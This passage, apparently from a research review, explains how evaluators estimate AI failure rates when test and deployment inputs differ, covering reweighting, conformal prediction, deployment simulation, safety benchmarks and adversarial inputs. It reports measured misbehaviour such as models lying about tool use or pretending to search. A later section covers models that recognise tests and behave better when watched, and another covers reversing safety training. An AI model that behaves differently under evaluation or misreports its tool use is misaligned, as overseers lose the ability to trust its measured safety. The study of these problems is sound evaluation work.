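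They add that giving the missing inputs a tiny chance of appearing in testing wouldn't change these examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove the stronger result that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

The proof uses the Left/Right problem, described in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025). An algorithm gets one sample from each of two distributions and has to decide which of them produced a third sample. For any sample sizes, some cases have so many possible inputs that no algorithm can reliably do better than guessing.

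The same problem arises with failure rates. Suppose a billion possible prompts are divided at random into two halves, and the system fails on every prompt in one half and none in the other. Test prompts come from both halves, but deployment prompts come from only one. Overlap holds, and no density ratio is above 2. With 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 deployment prompts, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any prompt appears in both samples. Without a match, the evaluator can't tell whether the deployment failure rate is 0% or 100%. A match becomes likely only when each sample has more than about 30,000 prompts.

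*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) correctly objects that this result shows only that some domain adaptation problems are hard, not that the problem is hard in general. Failures in real systems usually follow patterns that an evaluator can learn, but the evaluator has to assume such a pattern because the data can't rule out the hard cases.

More encouragingly, Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are usually much easier to get than labelled ones. This works only if there is overlap. Without it, a million ungraded Welsh prompts would show how common Welsh is, but not how often the system fails in it.

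### Why overlap is a strong assumption in high dimension

The more an evaluator records about each input, the easier it becomes to tell deployment inputs from test inputs. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out the consequences for studies that compare treated and untreated patients. Their results apply to any two distributions whose density ratio always lies between a lower limit b and an upper limit B. If there are k features, the average difference between their means in the two distributions is at most

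√(λ · (1 − b) · (B − 1) / k)

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, λ is 1. For ratios between 1/21 and 21, the average difference can then be at most 0.44 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.044 with 10,000. A bounded ratio therefore requires the two distributions to be almost identical on most features, unless the features are strongly correlated. For normally distributed features, any difference at all between the distributions makes the ratio unbounded.

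The same theory lets evaluators check for extreme ratios by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are the same size and every ratio is between 1/19 and 19, no classifier can be right more than 95% of the time. In the earlier example with 384 dimensions, the best classifier was right 97.5% of the time, so some ratios must be at least 39 or at most 1/39.

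Researchers often respond by trimming, which means dropping inputs with extreme ratios. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can discard most of the data. If a classifier can tell test inputs from deployment inputs with 97.5% accuracy, at most a quarter of the combined inputs can have ratios between 1/9 and 9. A failure rate estimated after trimming also applies only to the remaining inputs.

They suggest looking for ways to remove features instead of inputs, as evaluators do when they weight on a summary of each prompt. This can restore overlap when the features that differ have no effect on failures, as in Chen and colleagues' example with an irrelevant second feature. But a poor summary can hide a gap. If the evaluator in the Welsh example records only the topic of each prompt, and the topics are equally common in both languages, every ratio is 1. The system may still fail on every Welsh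 prompt.

### What an evaluator can do about the gap

Reporting the whole range needs no further assumptions, but a range of 0.098% to 2.098% won't help a developer whose limit is 0.1%. The evaluator could instead restrict the claim to covered inputs and report a failure rate of 0.1% on English prompts, which make up 98% of deployment. That claim is accurate as long as the report includes the 98% figure, but it gives Welsh users no assurance.

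The developer can build the restriction into the system by having it abstain on uncovered inputs, for example by passing Welsh prompts to a person. If an abstention doesn't count as a failure, the deployment failure rate is 0.098%. This figure assumes the system recognises every uncovered input. If it fails to recognise 5% of Welsh prompts and answers them, those prompts make up 0.1% of deployment inputs, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.198%. Recognising Welsh is easy because the evaluator has examples from deployment. A kind of prompt that first appears after release is harder to catch, and the classifier may label it as covered with high confidence.

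Testing the missing inputs is usually the best response when the evaluator can get suitable prompts. If 300 randomly chosen Welsh prompts from deployment produce no failures, the Welsh failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This reduces the upper limit on the deployment failure rate from 2.098% to 0.118%, the same limit as we would get by assuming that the Welsh failure rate is at most ten times the English rate. If 3,000 such prompts produce no failures, the limit falls to 0.1%.

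### Agents that take many steps

The ratio for an agent's run is the product of the ratios for its steps, so a single step that testing could never produce, such as one with a new tool's output, makes the whole product undefined. Runs without such a step still have a defined ratio, so the evaluator can estimate their contribution to the failure rate.

Small gaps in coverage at each step add up over a run. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being uncovered, about 4.9% of 50-step runs and 18% of 200-step runs contain at least one uncovered step. The worst-case range for the failure rate per run is then 4.9 or 18 percentage points wide. In their survey of density ratios for whole runs, Chen and colleagues list restricting the claim to covered runs and reporting bounds as two standard remedies.

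Agents can also abstain partway through a run. If an agent hands over to a person at the first uncovered step, the evaluator needs to know only how often it fails before that step, and test runs can provide evidence about this. The developer must also make sure that stopping partway is safe. An agent that has deleted the old files but not yet written the new ones may do more harm by stopping than by continuing.

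## How well do these corrections work for language models?

Density-ratio methods have done best on data with a handful of input variables, such as wing-noise measurements and census records. They are harder to apply to prompts because a classifier can often tell two collections of text apart almost perfectly, which makes the estimated ratios extreme. Some researchers have changed the correction to handle this, while others test on prompts from recent use so that they don't need a correction.

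### Conformal prediction on exam questions

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a version of weighted conformal prediction on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They used 10,000 questions from 17 subjects, each with six possible answers. To create a shift, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. They tested 16 older open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with a target coverage of 90%. The nonconformity score of an answer was one minus the probability the model assigned to it.

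To estimate the density ratios, they converted each question into an embedding of 384 numbers. They then trained an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to tell the two subjects apart, and turned its probabilities into ratios in the usual way.

With ratios like these, ordinary weighted conformal prediction tends to return every answer. Suppose there are 590 calibration questions, about the average for one subject, and an equal number of new questions. The classifier gives each calibration question a 2% probability of coming from the new subject, and each new question 98%. The ratios are then about 0.02 for a calibration question and 49 for a new one. When the method combines one new question with the 590 calibration questions, the new question gets about 80% of the total weight. The method assigns that weight to an infinite score, so it returns all six answers for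 every new question.

Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new question's ratio with the largest ratio in the calibration set. In this example that ratio is 0.02, so the share at infinity falls from 80% to 1/591, or 0.17%, which makes the threshold finite. The threshold is also the same for every new question, so the system only has to calculate it once.

The replacement method also no longer flags unfamiliar prompts. If testing was entirely in English, a Welsh prompt has an infinite ratio, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction returns every answer. The replacement doesn't use the prompt's own ratio. Because all the English calibration prompts have the same ratio, it applies the same threshold as unweighted conformal prediction, even to Welsh prompts. The same happens to type A prompts when the calibration set contains none of them.

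Lin and colleagues expect their method to become more cautious when all the calibration ratios are low, but with their default setting it does not. Halving every calibration ratio also halves the weight at infinity, so all the shares stay the same. The method becomes more cautious only when the ratios are uneven. If n_eff is the effective sample size of the calibration set, the share at infinity is between

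1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1)

An effective sample size of 81 or more keeps this share at or below 10%, so the threshold is always finite for a 90% target. For an allowed failure rate of 0.1%, every user gets the full set if the effective sample size is below 999, and the average MMLU subject here has only about 590 questions.

In the experiments, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs of subjects for every model, and for several models it missed the 90% target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models and helped most on the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst. The prediction sets grew only modestly. Results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier.

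It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from weighting the right questions. Uneven ratios also put more mass at infinity, which raises the threshold no matter which questions get the weight. This extra caution matters, because coverage could be too low on the most different pairs when the researchers reduced the mass at infinity. They mainly compared their method with ordinary conformal prediction, and a cruder but equally cautious method might have done about as well.

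The guarantee is also weaker than the original one. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ E[π_i · TV_i]

where π_i is the share of mass on calibration question i. TV_i is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if calibration question i and the new question swapped places. Under some independence assumptions, it is on average at most twice the distance between the two questions' own score distributions. If that distance averages 0.05, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 80%.

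This error term depends on the new questions' scores, so nobody can measure it without the correct answers to those questions. It usually stays above zero even if the density ratios are perfect, because it compares the new question with each calibration question separately. The bound may therefore be very pessimistic, but an evaluator cannot check this without deployment labels. Lin and colleagues show that the term is small if questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, which is another smoothness assumption.

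### Testing on recent prompts

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids estimating density ratios by drawing its test prompts from recent use. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations that people had with its predecessor, and a grading model checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. If people use the two models in much the same way, every density ratio is close to 1, so the unweighted failure rate serves as the forecast.

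Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for two earlier models were retrospective.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The challenging prompts are ones that earlier models had failed on, and the researchers used past deployments to convert results on these prompts into forecasts.

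| Failures per 100,000 replies | Previous model's rate | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | – | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
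| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The typical forecast was good, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 across the 20 categories. Over all 60 forecasts for the three models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety decision.

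Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and a preregistered test found no overall advantage. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, so the previous rate was already a good forecast for them. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight. Categories with changes this large matter most when deciding whether to release a model.

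The simulation gave closer forecasts than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories where both were available. A statistical test of this comparison gave a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat the result as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The simulation's much better record at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall is stronger evidence in its favor.

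A hard test set can be uninformative about failure rates in deployment. None of the four models failed on any of the challenging extremism prompts, yet they failed in deployment at rates from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Reweighting the test results would not have helped, because any weighted average of zeros is zero.

### Changed prompts and an imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users send different prompts to the new model or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on older conversations. Its own conversations contain the prompts users sent it, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real failure rates comes from the simulation or from chance.

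The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, since the change in prompts alone accounted for at most a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that served real users, and they have since fixed it. Errors from the simulation and from the change in prompts can partly cancel, so correcting only one can make a forecast worse.

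Density ratios can correct only the error caused by changes in the prompts. Even perfect ratios would have left most of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking uncorrected, and an evaluator who saw only the prompts would have had no sign of the remaining error.

The prompts still drift. Failure rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but they now think sampling the most recent traffic might have worked better.

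Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by company staff. Another language model simulated the tools' replies. A third model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulating model could consult the original run, the code files, past tool replies and read-only network services. Random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated Codex traffic.

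### How rare is too rare?

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one, because an auditor has to notice it first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could then be 95% confident of finding every one with a rate above roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misalignment. It could have missed a rarer kind, or a more common one if the assumption was wrong.

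The sample also excludes deployment traffic from business accounts, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who opted out of data sharing. A forecast for the remaining traffic gives little information about prompts that occur only in the excluded traffic.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

In the WildChat test, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 of the public conversations for each of three models, without reweighting them towards current use. The forecasts were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but 63.9% of the time they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

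Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but a forecast must be far below 0.1% to show that the real rate is below 0.1%. In the six categories most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

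An outsider also can't see the model's private reasoning, which the graders use to identify some kinds of dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How far safety benchmarks are from ordinary prompts

Many public safety tests are not designed to represent ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two of the best known, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400, and nearly all of them ask for something harmful.

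Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words that prompts share and by their embeddings.

| Average similarity | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between the benchmarks and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as they are to real queries. Part of this gap is expected, because people use chatbots for so many purposes that two random real queries probably have little in common either. An average similarity can't be converted into a density ratio, but the figures suggest that ratios between such a benchmark and ordinary traffic would be extreme, and that much of that traffic would have no counterpart in the benchmark.

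Kaur stresses that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Deployment also includes deliberate attacks and attempts at misuse, and a benchmark of harmful requests could resemble these even if it is far from ordinary prompts. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

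Suppose 1% of deployment prompts are harmful requests and AdvBench represents them perfectly. With no failures in 520 tests, the failure rate on harmful requests is below about 0.57% with 95% confidence, so they add at most 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate. The benchmark provides no upper bound on the failure rate for the other 99% of prompts. An evaluator may reasonably assume that a model seldom gives dangerous help to people who haven't asked for it, but that assumption doesn't cover failures such as fabricated facts, which occur in ordinary conversations.

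Benchmark prompts also tend to come in families built from the same template, and a model often fails on several members of a family or on none. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. The effective sample size calculated from density ratios doesn't account for this loss, so a reweighted benchmark can suffer from both.

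### When the ratio is known exactly

Reweighting a model's responses doesn't require a classifier to estimate the ratio. A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. An evaluator with access to these probabilities for two models can calculate the exact ratio between them for any response. Experiments that reweight responses are therefore a good test of what goes wrong when the ratio has no estimation error.

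To reverse safety training in their method, ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues change the probability of each token u:

log p_a(u) = log p_before(u) + a · (log p_before(u) − log p_after(u)) − constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting a to −1 gives the model after safety training, and setting it to 0 gives the model before it. Higher values push the model further in the unsafe direction. A scan that needs no graded responses suggests a value of a at which failures are common but not universal. The evaluator then grades 1,024 responses at that value. In the earlier token-comparison example, a was 4.5 and 124 of the responses were failures.

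The same failures give two estimates of the rate at any other setting b. The reweighted estimate multiplies each one by its exact ratio:

(1/n) · Σ p_b(y)/p_a(y), summed over the failures y

The extrapolated estimate uses the failure rate in the sample and its slope:

(failures/n) · exp((b − a) · s)

Here s is the average, over the sampled failures, of how fast a response's log probability rises with a. Apart from sampling error, s equals the slope of the log failure rate at a. The evaluator assumes that this slope stays the same from a to b.

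For example, suppose the failure rate is 12.1% at a = 4.5 and increases fivefold with each unit of a. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units lower, so its estimated failure rate is 12.1%/5^5.5, or about 0.0017%. If the estimated slope of the log failure rate were 10% too low, this estimate would be about 2.4 times too high.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested reweighting and extrapolation on versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 41 failure rates that they could also measure directly. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 cases. For the 29 rates involving short pieces of code, the median error was a factor of 1.35 for reweighting and 1.36 for extrapolation. A second version of reweighting, which used graded trial runs to choose a, reduced the median error to 1.19 but needed about four times as many graded responses.

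The other 12 rates came from longer functions. Reweighting again had a slightly lower median error, 1.30 against 1.39, but its worst errors were much larger. The table shows seven of these rates. Each estimate is divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of directly observed failures whose exact code also appeared among the failures sampled from the altered model.

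| Security flaw and training step | Measured rate | Reweighted ÷ measured | Extrapolated ÷ measured | Failures also in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption, step 10 | 0.012% | 0.013 | 1.31 | 0% |
| Unsafe file loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 11 | 0.86 | 0% |
| Unsafe file loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.041 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Unchecked signatures, step 6 | 0.11% | 4.56 | 1.26 | 61% |
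| Predictable encryption, step 7 | 0.39% | 1.32 | 5.03 | 90% |
| Resource exhaustion, step 10 | 0.019% | 1.08 | 1.88 | 97% |
| Weak encryption, step 6 | 0.72% | 0.94 | 1.21 | 100% |

When nearly all the real failures appeared in the sample, the reweighted estimate was close to the measured rate. When few or none did, it could be far too low, or far too high if one rare failure appeared with a very large ratio. In the first row, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 77. The upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the measured rate, because resampling the same responses can't produce a kind of failure that none of them contains.

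The file-loading task, in which the model had to write a function that reads a file from an untrusted user, shows how this happens. Before safety training, the model typically failed by calling an unsafe loading function, and training nearly eliminated that mistake. In all the failures that remained at steps 8 and 9, the model called the safe function but didn't handle an error that function could raise, so the code failed the security test without loading anything unsafe. Reversing the training brought back mostly the old mistake. The altered model could still make the error-handling mistake, so overlap held, but it rarely did so in 1,024 responses.

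This is the same problem as a test set with no type A prompts. With exact ratios, the reweighted estimate is right on average over many samples, including a few with enormous ratios, but exact ratios don't help when a sample is missing the important failures. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues increased *a* by three units beyond the chosen value. The median error was still only 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283 because a single response that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate in an earlier sample didn't appear in the new one.

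Extrapolation avoids some of these misses because it relies on a steady trend rather than on sampling the same responses. But it was off by a factor of five in one row of the table and eight in another, and whether the trend bends at later values of a can't be determined from the failures at a single value. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both use the same sample and can miss the same failures.

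*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses the model partway through many responses and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they look to end in failure. It then copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any grouping, and the same sample still gives an unbiased estimate if the evaluator later changes the definition of a failure. But the method has no good way to focus sampling on failures that show no sign in the early text.

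All these methods hold the prompts fixed, so they estimate how often a model fails on those prompts. The failure rate in deployment also depends on the mix of prompts, and an evaluator who reweights both prompts and responses has to multiply the two ratios.

### Reweight old tests or run new ones?

An evaluator who can run the system on fresh deployment prompts and grade the results should usually do that. In the running example, 500 fresh prompts give as precise an estimate as reweighting 10,000 old tests. A fresh sample also requires no density ratios and can include any kind of prompt in current use.

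Even recent prompts go out of date, particularly when a new model attracts new uses. The evaluator can reweight them to match the newest ungraded traffic. The two sets are similar, so most of the ratios should be close to 1, where reweighting works best.

For rare failures, an even better approach is to draw fresh prompts with unequal but known probabilities, as surveys do. Suppose a developer's filter flags all type A prompts in recent traffic. Testing 5,000 flagged prompts and 5,000 others, then weighting each group by its share of traffic, gives a standard error of 0.015 percentage points, compared with 0.047 for a simple random sample of 10,000. The ratios are known because the developer chose the sampling probabilities. If the filter misses some type A prompts, the estimate is noisier but still unbiased, because unflagged prompts can also be selected.

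Williams and colleagues suggest using this kind of skewed sampling to extend deployment simulation to rarer failures. Kim and colleagues' experiments with maths problems show that weighting can work well when the ratios over inputs are known. For models that failed between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. The gain would probably be much smaller if failures were scattered across ordinary conversations rather than clustered on particular numbers.

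Reweighting an existing test set is the only option when the evaluator can't run or grade new tests. For instance, the old tests may have taken experts months to grade, or used an answer key that real prompts don't have. Privacy rules may also let a company count its users' prompts by topic and language but not replay them through a new model. The company could publish those counts, and outsiders could use them to reweight their own tests, as long as prompts within each group are similar enough in testing and deployment.

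Reweighting by prompt type is also the only option for a deployment that doesn't exist yet. A developer planning to launch in a new market can't sample its prompts, but can estimate the failure rate if type A prompts rose to 5% of traffic. With the failure rates in the running example, it would be 5% × 20% + 95% × 0.01%, or about 1%. The developer has to guess the new mix, and the estimate leaves out any kind of prompt that the old tests didn't include.

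## Which differences between testing and deployment can input weights not correct?

Importance weighting and weighted conformal prediction assume covariate shift, so they give the right answer only if the system is as likely to fail on a given input in deployment as it was in testing. If this is false, good overlap and exact density ratios don't correct the error.

Let f_P(x) be the chance of failure on input x in testing, and f_Q(x) the chance in deployment. The deployment failure rate is then

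E_Q[f_Q] = E_P[w · f_P] + E_Q[f_Q − f_P]

Reweighting estimates only the first term. The second term is the average change in the chance of failure over deployment inputs. Suppose a software update in the running example raises the chance of failure on ordinary prompts from 0.01% to 0.1%. The reweighted estimate still averages 0.22%, but the true rate is now 0.31%.

### Why ungraded inputs cannot reveal the change

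Graded tests and ungraded deployment inputs provide evidence about p, q and f_P, but none about f_Q. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) gives the simplest case. If the input mix is identical in testing and deployment, a method that uses only the inputs will estimate that performance hasn't changed, even though the outcomes could have changed in any way. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal such a change. Missing overlap is at least visible in the deployment sample, for example as Welsh prompts that the tests lacked.

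A different assumption, called sparse joint shift, allows outcomes and a few input features to shift together, as long as the other features keep the same distribution given the outcome and the shifted features. If those other features differ enough between outcomes, evaluators can estimate the new mix of outcomes from the deployment inputs. For example, if a disease becomes more common in one region, more patients there will have its symptoms, and evaluators can see that increase before anyone is tested. On datasets with natural shifts, a method based on this assumption reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But evaluators can't confirm from ungraded inputs that only a few features shifted, so the method still depends on an untestable assumption.

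### Different settings for the same model

Developers often change how a model runs without retraining it. They may quantise it, which stores its parameters at lower precision to save memory, or change its temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next token. Either change can alter the probabilities of the model's answers to a question, and therefore the answers' nonconformity scores.

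Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the effect in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026). They tested eight small language models on four datasets, using twelve combinations of precision and temperature. For the main comparison, they calibrated under each combination but always deployed at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target coverage was 90%, and the table shows averages over the eight models.

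| Dataset | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst | All settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but in the worst settings, coverage for six of the eight models fell below the target.

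The questions came from the same distribution throughout, so every density ratio is 1 and weighting changes nothing. A lower temperature can reduce coverage because it makes a model more confident even when it is wrong. Suppose the model gives 60% to a wrong answer, 30% to the right one and 10% to a third. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them, giving 78%, 20% and 2%. The right answer's score, one minus its probability, rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so a threshold of 0.75 now excludes it.

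The size of the effect is hard to predict. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept 4-bit precision and averaged over deployment temperatures, average coverage on DBpedia-14 with mismatched settings ranged from 57% to 92%, depending on the model. Their simplest remedy is to calibrate separately under each setting and use the highest threshold. This restored coverage in almost every case, but it made the prediction sets larger and protects only against the settings used in calibration. A developer who knows the deployment settings can calibrate under them. OpenAI suspects that its largest forecasting errors came from a similar problem, a difference in the software that generates replies.

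### Different conversations around the same question

In some systems, a language model sees other models' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models to a target coverage of 90% on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. When the models then saw the same questions with a conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. It rose above the target when the others disagreed or all gave the right answer.

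If the input is the question alone, every ratio is again 1. Even an evaluator who knew which questions would come with a misleading conversation couldn't use weights to correct for the conversation's effect, because the same question can appear with or without it.

The evaluator could instead treat the question and the conversation together as the input. The chance of failure given both is the same in testing and deployment, so the difference becomes covariate shift. But computing the weights then requires a distribution of deployment conversations, and Hu and Su point out that an attacker can change the conversations after seeing any estimate. Overlap would also fail in their experiment because the calibration questions came without any conversation.

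The larger description works better when nobody is trying to mislead the model. If customers' chats are simply longer than test chats, the distribution of customers' chats may be fairly stable, and the evaluator can include some long chats in the test and weight them.

Hu and Su also recalibrated the models as one combined system on questions with misleading conversations. Coverage returned to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. This remedy requires the developer to know about the problem in advance.

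### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave better when a prompt contains signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar benchmark format. Suppose every test prompt contains such a cue and no deployment prompt does, and the model fails on 0.02% of requests with the cue and 0.5% of the same requests without it.

If the evaluator's description of the input leaves out the cue, every test prompt gets a weight of 1 and the estimated deployment failure rate is 0.02%. The covariate shift assumption fails because the same request is 25 times as likely to cause a failure in deployment. If the description includes the cue, each full input has the same chance of failure in both settings, but no test prompt could have occurred in deployment. Overlap therefore fails, every test prompt gets a weight of zero, and the worst-case range for the deployment failure rate is 0%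 to 100%.

In practice, the cues are less clear-cut, so test and deployment prompts may still overlap. Suppose the model classifies 5% of test prompts and 90% of deployment prompts as real. Each test prompt it classifies as real then gets a weight of 18 (90/5), and 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 620. To compute these weights, the evaluator has to know which prompts the model classifies as real.

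In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, so later models may do better. But the real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

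A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found only weak links between detecting tests and behaving differently in them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models had a gap above 1% in how often they complied with requests. These results are reassuring for common failures, but a gap of less than one percentage point can still be much larger than an allowed failure rate of 0.1%.

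Developers can look for signs that a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rates of such mentions in safety evaluations and deployment traffic, and finds them similar except on a jailbreak evaluation. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Making tests hard to recognise is a more direct solution, and replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, helps achieve this. If the best possible classifier can tell test prompts from deployment prompts with accuracy a, given equal numbers of each, the system's failure rates on the two can differ by at most 2a − 1. This limit assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the full prompt. An accuracy of 51% limits the difference to 2 percentage points, which is still 20 times an allowed failure rate of 0.1%.

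### Attackers who choose the inputs

The weights require a fixed deployment distribution, Q. An attacker can study the system before deciding what to send, so Q depends on the system and changes whenever the developer fixes a weakness. In the running example, an attacker who discovers type A prompts could send only those. The failure rate on the attacker's prompts would then be 20%, and ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of causing at least one failure.

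After this attack, the evaluator could describe it with weights by giving type A a ratio of 2,000 and everything else zero. But the evaluator couldn't have estimated those weights from traffic before the attack.

Overall coverage can also hide a targeted attack. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who didn't know the correct answers but chose the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

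Kaur argues that a harm rate found by red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) depends on the attack procedure and scoring rule as well as the model. An evaluator can therefore report the rate under a specified procedure, but can't treat it as the failure rate for attacks in general.

How much evidence a failed attack campaign provides depends on how differently the campaign would fare against safe and unsafe systems. In Kaur's example, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe system and a 10% chance against a safe one, so if it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 tests without a system failure. A campaign with a 90% chance of success against both kinds of system provides no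 evidence when it fails. These numbers are hypothetical, and measuring the real ones would require systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

### Failures that occur together

Even with the right weights, a test set can contain much less information than its size suggests, which is why evaluators correct for families of related prompts. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It draws about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, and results within a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. The roughly 5,200 questions therefore contain only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

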